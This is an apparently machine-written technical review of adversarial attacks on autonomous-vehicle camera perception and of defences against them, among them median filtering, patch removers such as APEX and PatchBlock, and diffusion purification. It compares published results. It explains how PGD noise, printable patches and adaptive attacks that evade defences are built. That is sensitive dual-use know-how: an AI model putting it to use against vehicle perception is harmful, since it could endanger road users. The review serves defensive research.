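# Defending driving perception against both full-image noise and adversarial patches

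## The two kinds of attack and how defences are scored

An automated vehicle relies on cameras to work out what surrounds it, and neural networks turn each image into a description that the rest of the driving software can use. An object detector draws a box around each road user and sign it finds, and gives the box a label and a confidence score. A segmentation model assigns each pixel to a class such as road, pavement or pedestrian, and a depth model estimates how far away each part of the scene is. A planner then uses these outputs to choose a path. Some newer "end-to-end" designs train the whole chain together, from camera image to planned path or steering command.

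An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see, even when comparing the altered image with the original. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, point out that perception errors in a vehicle usually spread to planning and control, with little or no human oversight. If perception misses a pedestrian, the vehicle may therefore plan a path through them. They also note that Tesla's driving systems leave out radar and lidar (laser ranging), so neither can provide readings that would expose a camera error.

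Attacks on driving cameras take two main forms. A global perturbation, or full-image noise, changes every pixel by a small amount, usually too little to see. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, such as a sticker on a sign, that covers a small area but can set the pixels there to any value. Researchers have designed and tested most defences against only one of the two.

### What each attacker may change

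Treat an image as a long list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A global perturbation δ adds a little to every number in the list:

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The perturbation bound ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one colour value. Ordinary image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 researchers write the bound as a fraction such as 4/255. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result would no longer be a valid image.

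For a patch, the attacker has a mask M, a list of the same size that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and the patch's own content ξ:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ ξ, with every value of ξ between 0 and 1

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The patch replaces the image inside the mask, and the rest of the image stays the same. There is no ε because the attack is limited in how much area it can change, but not in how much it can change each pixel there.

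The standard way to find harmful noise is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and computes its gradient, which records how L would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value. Then the attacker repeats one update:

δ ← Π[δ + α · sign(∇L)]

In each round, every pixel value moves by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value that exceeds the bound back to it. The attack commonly runs for twenty rounds. The fast gradient sign method, an older and much weaker attack, takes a single large step of the same kind.

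Patch attacks also use the gradient, but they clip pixel values only to the range from 0 to 1. The designer of a patch cannot choose the angle or distance from which a camera will see it, so they usually optimise the patch to do harm on average across many images and random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. This is called expectation over transformation.

### Two changes of equal length

A worked example shows how far apart the two attack sets are. A 1280×720 colour image has 921,600 pixels with three values each, or 2,764,800 values in total. The Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so changing n values by an amount c each gives a length of c√n.

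Noise that changes every value in an image by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of 0.0157 × √2,764,800, or about 26. A square patch of roughly 30×30 pixels covers 0.1% of the same image, or some 2,765 values. Changing each of those values by 0.5 gives a length of 0.5 × √2,765, which is also about 26, but the largest change to any single value is 32 times greater in the patch than in the noise.

The square breaks the noise bound at every pixel it touches, and the noise alters pixels outside the mask, which the patch's condition forbids, so neither attack set contains the other. They overlap only in changes that are both faint and confined to the mask. Withstanding every perturbation within 4/255 therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand a small bright square, or vice versa. Realistic patches are bigger than the one in the example. If a car fills 200×200 pixels and a patch covers half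 its height and half its width, a change of 0.5 throughout the patch has a Euclidean length of about 87.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the shape of the change. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker does not have the weights. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) divides black-box attacks into those that query the model and learn from its confidence scores or final labels, and those built on a substitute model in the hope that they transfer. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get round it. A white-box attacker is not necessarily adaptive, because someone may have every weight of an object detector and still know nothing of the filter that cleans its images. Passing a test against such an attacker does not show that a defence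 can withstand an adaptive attack. The coverage of a defence is the set of attack types, strengths and levels of attacker knowledge against which somebody has shown it to work.

### Both attacks on the same planners

Few studies compare the two attacks on the same driving software. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) compares them on four planners: DiffusionDrive and three versions of a system called GTRS. In the final step of all four, a network scores a fixed set of candidate paths, as many as 16,384 in the largest version, and the vehicle takes the highest-scoring path. No separate check of geometry or vehicle dynamics follows. Because many candidates score almost equally well, a small shift in the image features can give an unsafe path the highest score.

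Their attack, DERAIL, exploits this by optimising the path itself. Its loss rewards driving forward regardless of other vehicles, drifting sideways, and braking abruptly. They measured the outcome on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, which simulates the chosen path and combines collisions, road departures, progress and comfort into one score. They limited the noise to 8/255, applied it only to the front camera, and optimised it with 20 rounds of PGD for each scene. For the patch attack, they used a single pattern for a whole driving log and pasted it over the nearest vehicle at half the height and half the width of the vehicle's box. They call the patch attack physical, but they tested it only in software.

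| Planner | Collision rate under noise (clean → attacked) | Score lost to noise | Collision rate under patch (clean → attacked) | Score lost to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 60.0% | 1.3% → 13.6% | 13.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 80.1% | 9.3% → 10.7% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 72.9% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 7.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 39.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 3.3% |

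The clean rates differ between the two halves of the table because the patch tests kept only scenes with a suitable vehicle close ahead. Noise harmed every planner far more than the patch did. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to one patch having to work on every frame, while the noise was computed separately for each. That can explain only part of the gap, because DiffusionDrive still collided in 34.7% of scenes when they applied one precomputed noise pattern to every frame, compared with 44.3% with tailored noise on the same logs. Most of the gap probably comes from the patch's small area and shifting position.

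How to interpret a test of a defence also depends on the attack's objective and strength. Ordinary PGD, with the same bound but aimed at the model's training loss, raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate to only 9.1%, and an attack that only scrambled the image features left it at 1.0%. A defence that stops ordinary PGD may therefore have stopped only a mild form of attack. On GTRS-Aug, noise of 2/255 already produced collisions in 30.4% of scenes. The rate rose to 50.6% at 8/255 and levelled off at 54.4% from 16/255 upwards, so a tighter bound improves safety less than one might expect.

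The reported success rate of 100% for noise counts any drop in the driving score, however small. By that standard, a patch of random colours also succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases across all logs. The paper's conclusion gives collision rates of up to 60.4%, but that number is GTRS-DP's off-road rate. The highest collision rate under noise in the main comparison is 50.7%. The patch results may also somewhat overstate how well the patches work, since the team trained and tested each patch on the same log.

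*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) deals only with fixed noise patterns, computing one for each video clip to make an end-to-end driving model both steer right and speed up. The 14 clips were 15 to 66 frames long, half from a simulator and half from real roads. On the simulated clips, with a bound of 2/255, the pattern shifted the steering of two models by an average of 29.2° and 25.6° and their speed by about 22 and 20 km/h. Under the same bound, the fast gradient sign method shifted the first model's steering by 1.0°. On real footage the effect was much smaller, 3.5° and 11 km/h, despite a looser bound of 5/255. The model in that test also uses data on motion between frames, which the attackers did not alter.

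These errors were measured on recorded video. The simulated car never left its course, so the experiment does not show what a wrong steering command would have caused. Zhang and colleagues also derived each pattern from the same clip they tested it on, so it remains open whether a pattern prepared in advance would work on a street the attacker had never filmed.

### How each attack could reach a vehicle

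An attacker can print a patch and fix it to a sign or the back of a lorry, where the camera will see it, without access to the target vehicle. Researchers have already tried this with a printed stop sign on a road. Full-image noise is harder to deliver because no printed object can lay a pattern as faint as 4/255 over the entire view of a moving camera. The attacker has to alter the image data between the sensor and the model, or interfere with the sensor itself, as researchers have done with sound and electromagnetic signals.

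It is disputed whether that makes full-image noise a realistic threat on the road. Sceptics argue that an intruder who can rewrite the camera feed has little need for subtlety, since they could erase the pedestrian from the picture. Computing the noise also takes time. Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds per pattern, and a driving camera delivers many frames in that time. The survey by Yan and Yin lists PGD as an attack without a physical form, but this is weak evidence because the same list marks a nearly identical method as physical. The inventors of that method had photographed printed copies of their altered images.

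Bouzidi and colleagues, however, assume an intruder who can intercept the camera feed. They deliberately give this intruder full knowledge of the model, as the worst case a defender should plan for. Computing the noise patterns in advance largely removes the objection that the attacker would not have enough time. An attacker might also prefer faint noise because, unlike a crude forgery, it would not be visible to anyone who reviewed the stored footage after a crash.

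The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about how likely noise attacks are. In both experiments, the researchers added the noise directly to stored images, and neither team showed how it could get into a moving car. Patches are the more immediate danger on the road. Noise is still the harsher test of a model, as the planner results show, and a vehicle maker worried about compromised software has reason to treat it as a threat in its own right.

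### Raising an alarm and staying correct

A defence can be designed to detect attacks or to withstand them. An attack detector raises an alarm if it judges that an image has been tampered with, but it does not repair the image. The vehicle still lacks a reliable view of the road and has to slow down, hand over control or rely on other sensors. A robust model keeps giving correct outputs on attacked images, but may not signal that an attack is happening. Detection and robustness need separate scores because a high score for one implies nothing about the other.

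An attack detector typically computes a suspicion value for each image and raises the alarm above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags:

false positive rate = clean images flagged / all clean images

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also disturbs more clean images. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A perfect attack detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image receives a higher suspicion value than a randomly chosen clean one.

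The AUC is convenient for ranking methods, but it includes thresholds that no vehicle could use. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the attack detector judges each frame separately, a false positive rate of 1% means 18 false alarms a minute from that camera with no attack under way. The share of attacks caught at a false positive rate far below 1% is more useful to an engineer, and it cannot be determined from an AUC of 0.99 alone.

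For an object detector that must stay correct, the usual score is average precision (AP). It begins with the overlap between a predicted box and the true one, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Under AP50 a box counts as correct if it has the right label and an overlap of at least 50%. Two ratios follow:

precision = correct boxes / all predicted boxes

recall = correct boxes / all real objects

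As the confidence threshold falls, the object detector reports more boxes, so recall rises and precision tends to drop. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, calculated as the sum of (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) · Pᵢ₊₁ over successive points with recall R and precision P. mAP is the mean AP over all object classes. A "false positive" here is a box with no matching object, not a false alarm on a clean image. Evaluating a robust model requires at least two such scores, one on attacked images and one on clean images, because many defences improve resistance to attacks but reduce accuracy on clean images.

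AP can overstate how well a patch hides a pedestrian. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, observe that a patch often breaks one good box around a pedestrian into several poor ones. If two small boxes each overlap the true box by less than half, AP50 records one missed person and two false detections, even though a vehicle would still brake for either box. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test, in which a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true one, and an attack on an image succeeds if it hides at least one person.

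The two measures can differ widely. Cao and colleagues trained a patch on the object detector YOLOv2 and tested it on YOLOv3. The mAP fell to 16.5%, on a scale where YOLOv3's own predictions on the clean images would score 100%, but the patch completely hid at least one person in only 50.2% of the images. The danger extends to road scenes. A patch they trained with YOLOv3 on low-resolution photographs hid at least one person in 67.7% of the images from BDD100K, a set of 1280×720-pixel driving images. Their measure can be higher than the ordinary success rate per person, because hiding one person in a crowd is enough to count the whole image.

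The same weakness can distort the evaluation of a defence, because a method that only removed the surplus boxes would raise mAP without recovering the hidden pedestrians.

A patch also makes detection harder simply by covering part of the object. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, allow for this with control patches. They optimised their patch, AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each during training so that neither dominated, and then tested it on a third object detector, SSD. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, SSD's mAP was 56.9% with a plain grey patch and 32.1% with AdvAD, so the pattern itself accounts for a loss of about 25 points. They give no figure for images without a patch, so it is unknown how much the grey patch lowered mAP. For their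 tests in a driving simulator and with printed patches, they show example pictures but report no measured rates. The paper is therefore good evidence that AdvAD transfers between object detectors, but much weaker evidence that it works on the road.

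## Filtering, patch removal and image restoration

A vehicle maker can try to clean the camera image before the perception model processes it. The maker can add this kind of defence to an existing system without changing or retraining the model. Simple filters alter every pixel slightly, which can remove faint noise. Patch removers search for a conspicuous region and erase it. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image and then uses a generative model to restore it.

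### Simple filters

A median blur replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood. In a 3×3 window, a value far above or below the other eight is never the median, so the filter removes isolated spikes while preserving most edges. It does little to an adversarial patch. In a 30×30 patch, 784 of the 900 pixels have a window that lies entirely inside the patch, so the filter replaces each of them with a value the attacker chose.

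Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. Three bits per colour give eight levels, 0.143 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A value that an attacker shifts by 4/255, or about 0.016, usually still rounds to the same level. But about one value in nine is close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, and its rounded value then changes by a whole level, nine times the attacker's change. A change of 0.5 inside a patch spans three or four levels, so rounding does not remove it.

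Randomisation resizes the image by a random amount and pads the edges, sometimes adding extra noise. An attacker's noise, tuned to one exact pixel grid, then no longer lines up with the model's input. Patches are harder to disrupt this way, because their designers optimise them over random shifts and changes of scale.

An adaptive attacker can include any of these filters in the attack. Gradients pass through a median blur. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the filter is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

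### Testing the filters on OpenPilot and YOLOv8

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these filters on two perception tasks. For distance estimation, they ran Supercombo, the neural network in Comma.ai's driver-assistance system OpenPilot, on recorded driving video to predict the distance to the vehicle in front. For sign detection, they used the object detector YOLOv8, set up to find only stop signs.

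The tests for both tasks used random Gaussian noise, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. The distance tests also used CAP-Attack, which updates a pattern on the vehicle ahead from frame to frame, and the stop-sign tests also used RP2, a method for designing printable stickers.

In the distance tests, Chen and colleagues applied every attack, even Gaussian noise and Auto-PGD, only to the region of the lead vehicle. In the stop-sign tests, only RP2 has a mask that confines the change to the sign. The formulas for the other attacks contain no mask, so those attacks presumably covered the whole image, although Chen and colleagues do not say so. Only the stop-sign results can therefore show how the same defence handles both full-image noise and a local pattern.

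| Attack on stop signs | No defence | Median blur | Bit-depth reduction | Randomisation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 70.49 | 94.64 | 70.17 | 82.95 | 99.45 |
| FGSM | 72.65 | 85.49 | 74.04 | 75.58 | 97.81 |
| Auto-PGD | 95.09 | 98.84 | 93.82 | 93.37 | 99.50 |
| RP2 (on the sign only) | 88.97 | 89.54 | 88.97 | 87.39 | 93.74 |

The scores are mAP50 in per cent. Median blur was the best of the simple filters and recovered most of the loss under Gaussian noise, the easiest case because nobody had optimised the noise against the model. Against RP2, no filter changed the score by more than 1.6 points, which fits the argument that filters leave a solid pattern largely intact. DiffPIR (last column), an image-restoration method built on a diffusion model, did best against every attack.

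The Auto-PGD row is suspicious because an optimised attack should do more harm than random noise of the same size, yet it did far less. Either the two had different strengths or the optimisation went wrong. Chen and colleagues give no perturbation bound for any attack, so readers cannot tell from the table how much noise a median blur withstands. They also report no adaptive attack.

In the distance tests, a positive error means the model overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead. Overestimating is more dangerous than underestimating, because the car may brake too late. Each cell below gives the average error in metres for vehicles within 20 m, then for vehicles 60 to 80 m away.

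| Attack on the lead vehicle | No defence | Median blur | Bit-depth reduction | Randomisation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 / 0.14 | −0.02 / −1.89 | 1.66 / −2.57 | 4.51 / −24.18 | −1.06 / −5.27 |
| FGSM | 18.34 / 4.65 | 17.60 / 1.02 | 19.47 / −0.89 | 4.62 / −21.99 | 6.60 / −5.03 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 / 8.49 | 25.57 / 2.20 | 28.87 / 0.94 | 5.04 / −21.25 | 4.98 / −3.77 |
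| CAP-Attack | 29.62 / 6.83 | 25.55 / 1.98 | 28.17 / 0.64 | 4.73 / −21.38 | 8.42 / −4.08 |

At close range, median blur and bit-depth reduction left most of the error in place. Randomisation cut the Auto-PGD error there from 34.45 m to 5.04 m, but its errors were almost the same whatever the attack. Gaussian noise was nearly harmless without a defence, yet with randomisation the model's estimates were 4.5 m too high at close range and 24 m too low at long range. Randomisation itself must be causing most of that error.

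The errors under randomisation are close to zero between 20 and 40 m, positive below that range and negative above it. This pattern would arise if randomisation obscured the vehicle and the model's predictions moved towards a typical distance of about 30 m. Chen and colleagues offer a compatible explanation for the long-range errors, which is that random resizing can destroy the few pixels a distant vehicle covers.

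Part of the long-range improvement from the other filters is also misleading. Bit-depth reduction lowered the Auto-PGD error at 60 to 80 m by about 7.5 m, but it lowered the estimate by 2.7 m even under harmless noise. About a third of the gain may therefore be a downward bias that offsets the overestimate caused by the attack. These figures are also averages of signed errors, so large errors in opposite directions could cancel out and give a small average.

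Chen and colleagues also retrained both models on stored attacked images. Retraining on a mixture of four attacks brought Supercombo's close-range error under Auto-PGD down to 5.84 m, without adding computation during driving. Retraining on a single attack could make a model more vulnerable to a different one. YOLOv8 retrained on RP2's local patterns scored 40.78% under FGSM noise, against 72.65% for the original model. The tests also appear to have used stored images rather than new attacks computed against the retrained models, which makes them easier to pass.

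The paper cites an error of −43.04 m at 60 to 80 m under Gaussian noise as evidence that mixed training harms long-range estimates. At the same distance, the same model was off by less than 1.5 m under each of the three stronger attacks, so the −43.04 m figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### How a patch remover finds its target

A patch that is strong enough to fool a model usually looks different from its surroundings. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS), one of the older patch removers, looks for regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and smooths them. Jedi uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a small window are:

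H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the window's pixels that fall into brightness band k. With 16 bands, a window of clear sky whose pixels all fall into one band has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window whose pixels are spread evenly across all the bands has 4 bits. Jedi treats unusually high entropy as a sign of a patch, then covers the region and fills it in.

Other patch removers learn from examples of patches. SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a network to mark the pixels of a patch, and NAPGuard trains one to find patches that imitate natural objects. PAD needs no patch examples and instead combines two maps of suspicious areas with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large general-purpose network that divides an image into regions.

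*Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, presents APEX, a recent system that combines several of these ideas. The system is designed to work without any training on adversarial patches, such as a square printed on a pedestrian's jacket.

APEX first runs the ordinary object detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1 instead of about 0.5. A patch that hides a pedestrian typically pushes the detector's confidence below 0.5 but rarely below 0.1, so the detector usually still draws a box around the pedestrian. APEX then crops the image to this box so that the patch fills more of the area it analyses.

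It then computes two heatmaps for the crop. For the first, it blurs the crop and compares small neighbouring blocks by their mutual information, which measures how far the brightness values in one block predict those in the next:

I(P;Q) = Σ p(u,v) log [p(u,v) / (p(u) p(v))]

Here p(u,v) is the share of positions at which block P has brightness u and block Q has brightness v. APEX multiplies the result by a factor that grows with local entropy. The second heatmap marks places where the strength or direction of an edge changes abruptly, at full, half and quarter resolution.

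APEX averages the two maps and marks the hottest 15% of the pixels in the crop. Next, SAM divides the crop into segments. For each segment M, APEX compares the marked pixels B with the segment's area:

r = |M ∩ B| / |M|

APEX treats the segment as part of a patch if r exceeds 0.7. If the printed square covers 1,000 pixels and 750 of them are marked, r is 0.75 and APEX selects the square. If a face covers 1,000 pixels and 300 are marked, r is 0.3 and APEX leaves the face alone. APEX then enlarges the selected area slightly, and an image-completion network called LaMa fills it in from the surroundings. The object detector runs again on the repaired picture.

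APEX marks 15% of every crop, whether or not it contains a patch, so only the segment test keeps it from removing a busy but harmless texture. APEX can also miss a patch if the first step produces no box. At the threshold of 0.1, YOLOv3 found 96.8% of the people in one set of photographs but only 80.9% in another. APEX also discards boxes smaller than 16×16 pixels, which could matter for distant pedestrians.

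APEX's use of mutual information is also contradictory. Wang and colleagues argue that a patch lowers mutual information because it has nothing in common with its surroundings, but their formula, as printed, produces more heat where mutual information is high. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) instead removes patches based on the observation that they have unusually high mutual information.

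How both teams estimate the quantity may explain the disagreement. PatchBlock uses 50×50 blocks, which supply 2,500 pixel pairs, while two brightness values can combine in 65,536 ways. In a busy area most pairs occur only once, so the estimate is high even if the two blocks are unrelated. Both systems may therefore be measuring mainly how busy a texture is, much as an entropy map does.

PatchBlock is simpler than APEX. It cuts the image into overlapping blocks and passes their mutual information to an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data. The forest identifies unusual blocks because they take fewer splits to separate from the rest. PatchBlock then uses singular value decomposition to remove the finer detail from the most unusual blocks while keeping their dominant structure, and pastes them back into the image.

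### What the patch removers achieve

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison so far in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They generated 94 patches using 13 attack methods, with full knowledge of 11 object detectors, and pasted them onto photographs of people to make 94,000 images. Without a defence, the average AP50 for people was 30.7%. The table shows the nine defences without a mathematical guarantee, with each one's worst result in the last column.

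| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean AP50 | Lowest AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model of normal images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Two heatmaps and SAM | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Network trained on patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Sharp differences between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Adyolo | Network trained on patches | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | Network trained to mark patch pixels | 60.9% | 20.6% |
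| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | Excessive activation inside the model | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% |

All nine defences help on average, but the worst results are much lower than the means. On YOLOv7, which was already fairly resistant, two of the defences lowered the attacked model's score, from 65.1% without a defence to 63.7% with NutNet and 56.5% with DIFFender.

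How accurately a defense located patches was a poor predictor of how well it protected object detectors. NAPGuard outlined patches best, but NutNet gave better protection despite outlining them only moderately well. In Zheng and colleagues' 540 frames of printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them, so it fell behind several methods it had beaten on digital images. On a road, this mistake would hide a pedestrian even without an attack.

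Patches that look natural, such as a picture of a dog, are the hardest to find. They are also weaker than the usual garish patterns, and two such attacks left AP50 at 73.5% and 71.2%. SAC changed those scores by 0.2 points or less. Earlier researchers blamed such failures on a lack of fine, high-contrast detail in natural-looking patches, but Zheng and colleagues measured the detail and found little difference between natural-looking and conspicuous patches. They attribute the failures to the overall distribution of the patch images. Conspicuous patches resemble one another on a standard measure of similarity between sets of images, while natural-looking ones are less similar to them. Many defences rely on such statistical regularities to recognise a patch.

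Their retraining experiment supports that explanation for the learned methods. Training on the new, more varied collection raised AP50 by 15 points on average, but the gains were uneven. For one patch design that was not in the training data, SAC's score rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, while Adyolo's rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

Wang and colleagues report that APEX outperformed earlier methods in most of their tests. On YOLOv3, a widely used patch called AdvPatch reduced mAP to 38.5%. APEX restored it to 90.2%, PAD to 88.2% and SAC to 76.3%. APEX's lead over PAD was larger for a natural-looking, flower-shaped patch, where APEX reached 76.8% and PAD 60.2%. Wang and colleagues also pasted patches onto pedestrians in street scenes with five kinds of weather and lighting. APEX correctly located 71.9% of these patches and PAD 62.2%.

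A team's comparisons of its own method with others call for some caution. On YOLOv3, Wang and colleagues found that LGS performed much worse than SAC against all three conspicuous patches they tried. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, LGS averaged 85.1% on YOLOv3 and SAC averaged 72.9%. The two studies used different patches and settings, which evidently can reverse a ranking.

Wang and colleagues count a false positive when an image contains a patch but APEX removes too much of the area around it. This happened in 5.6% of images with conspicuous patches and 11.5% of those with natural-looking ones. They give no comparable rate for false alarms on clean images, which make up almost all of what a vehicle would see.

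PatchBlock has been less thoroughly tested on object detectors. On image classification, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used 1,000 photographs and a strong patch that cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 3%. PatchBlock restored it to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean images. For detecting people with YOLOv4, they report a rise from 14.28% to 92.86% on one dataset and from 17.07% to 100% on another. These figures are not directly comparable, because those before the defence are accuracies and those after it are average precision. They may also come from very few examples, since 14.28% is close to one in seven and 92.86% is thirteen in fourteen, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't report the size of the test set.

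### When the attacker knows the patch remover

An adaptive attacker adds a term to the patch's loss function that penalises the features the defence detects. Against LGS, the term rewards smoothness, and Zheng and colleagues found that this makes LGS easier to bypass. SAC was also easy to bypass. Jedi and Zmask were more resistant because the high entropy and excessive activation they detect seem to be part of what makes a patch effective, so suppressing them weakens the patch.

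PAD was among the most resistant, and DIFFender was less affected than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large, complex segmentation model and the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model, both of which make useful gradients hard to compute. This kind of resistance is less reassuring, because an attack that fails only for lack of a good gradient may succeed with a better approximation.

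Wang and colleagues tested APEX against three adaptive attacks. The first tried to suppress even the low-confidence boxes, the second matched the patch's average colour and contrast to its background, and the third did both. APEX restored AP to slightly below the level it reached against the attack without these adaptive terms. However, the adaptive attacks may have been weak. The first term, as printed, counts the boxes above a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it without a smooth substitute. The second term matches average colour and contrast but not mutual information itself. None of the three loss functions directly targets SAM or the edge heatmap.

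Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the perception model, but they report no attack designed against PatchBlock. Their results therefore cover only attackers who don't know PatchBlock is in use.

None of these three studies tests full-image noise, and the patch removers are unlikely to defend against it. They change only the region they select, so noise everywhere else reaches the model unaltered. The noise would also barely affect their measurements. For example, APEX computes entropy by sorting brightness into 16 bands, each about 0.063 wide, and a change of 4/255 is a quarter of that width.

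### Drowning the attack in noise

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure. It starts from the attacked image xₐ and mixes in random noise:

x(t\*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · z

Each entry of z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t\* increases. The image is unchanged at α = 1 and almost entirely noise when α is near 0. DiffPure stops adding noise early, then runs the diffusion model backwards to produce a clean-looking image for the classifier.

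Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distribution of attacked images steadily more similar to that of clean images. Eventually the two become indistinguishable, but by then the content of the picture has gone as well. They also derive a limit on how far the restored image x̂ can be from the clean image x, which holds with high probability:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

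Here δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with the amount of added noise, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms represent the damage the defence itself may cause. Adding more noise erases more of the attack, but the restored picture may differ more from the real one.

A numerical example shows why this causes trouble with patches. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and α is 0.96, the image keeps 98% of its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. This is about 13 times the size of a global perturbation of 4/255, so the noise hides the perturbation. A patch that changes pixels by 0.5 still stands out because the change is about 2.5 times the noise's standard deviation. The patch also forms a connected shape across many pixels, which the diffusion model may restore as if it were a real object.

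α would have to drop to about 0.024 for the added noise to hide the patch as thoroughly as it hides the faint full-image noise. The image would then keep only 15% of its contrast, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.99. That would also hide a pedestrian in a dark coat, and the diffusion model would have to generate most of the street.

DiffPure was tested against attacks of the kind it suits, with a bound of 4/255, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A ResNet-50 classifier with DiffPure got 40.9% of attacked images right and 67.8% of clean ones. The best of the rival ResNet-50 models, all trained on attacked images, got 37.9% of attacked images right. The attackers knew the defence and computed gradients through the whole restoration process. Much of the protection depends on randomness in the restoration. When Nie and colleagues removed it in a test on small images,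 accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

Even without patches, no single amount of noise was best. Nie and colleagues tested two attacks that limit pixel changes in different ways and a third that warps the image slightly, and the best t\* varied between 0.075 and 0.15. They tested only image classifiers, not object detectors, and did not try patches.

The stop-sign test by Chen and colleagues fills part of that gap. DiffPIR improved detection to at least 97.8% under the whole-image attacks and 93.7% under RP2. This is the best evidence in this section that one image-cleaning method can cover both kinds of attack, but it is limited because RP2 did only modest harm before cleaning and no attacker adapted to the defence.

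### Repainting the patch or varying the noise

*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for heavy noise by first finding the patch. It shrinks the image and has a diffusion model restore it to full size. The restored image differs most from the original where the patch was, because shrinking destroys the patch's fine pattern and the diffusion model would not normally produce anything like it. DiffPAD marks these differences, locates the patch with a sliding window, and repaints the area with the same diffusion model.

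The threshold for a suspicious difference depends on the patch's size, which is unknown in advance. Fu and colleagues prove that the restoration error has an upper limit, which grows in proportion to the patch's area. The actual error may not grow this way, so they also check the relationship on several attacks and models. DiffPAD then uses the total error in an image to set the threshold.

Their method assumes a single square patch, and they tested it on image classification and face recognition, not on driving. Repainting also keeps the rest of the picture close to the original, which preserves road users outside the patch but would also preserve full-image noise. DisPatch, another diffusion method that finds and repaints suspicious regions, has the same problem. Both methods therefore lack DiffPure's main advantage, which is that it treats every pixel.

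*Divide and Conquer* (2025) adds more noise where the perception model's attention is concentrated. This seems better suited to covering both attacks, because every pixel receives some noise and a patch that dominates the model's attention receives more. But real pedestrians and signs also attract the model's attention, and noise heavy enough to disrupt a strong patch could erase them too. The method therefore reduces the area affected by this trade-off but does not eliminate it.

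### Running time

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces a new image every 33 ms. The table converts published running times into the number of frames that arrive while the defence processes one image. These times were measured on different hardware, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Defence | Time per image | Frames arriving meanwhile | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filters | about 20 ms | less than 1 | Chen and colleagues |
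| LGS | 0.03–0.11 s | 1–3 | Wang and colleagues |
| SAC | 0.09–0.28 s | 3–8 | Wang and colleagues |
| PatchBlock (people, 416×416 pixels) | 0.32–1.38 s | 9–42 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| DiffPIR | 1–2 s | 30–60 | Chen and colleagues |
| Jedi | 2.0–3.4 s | 59–101 | Wang and colleagues |
| PAD | 4.2–6.1 s | 126–184 | Wang and colleagues |
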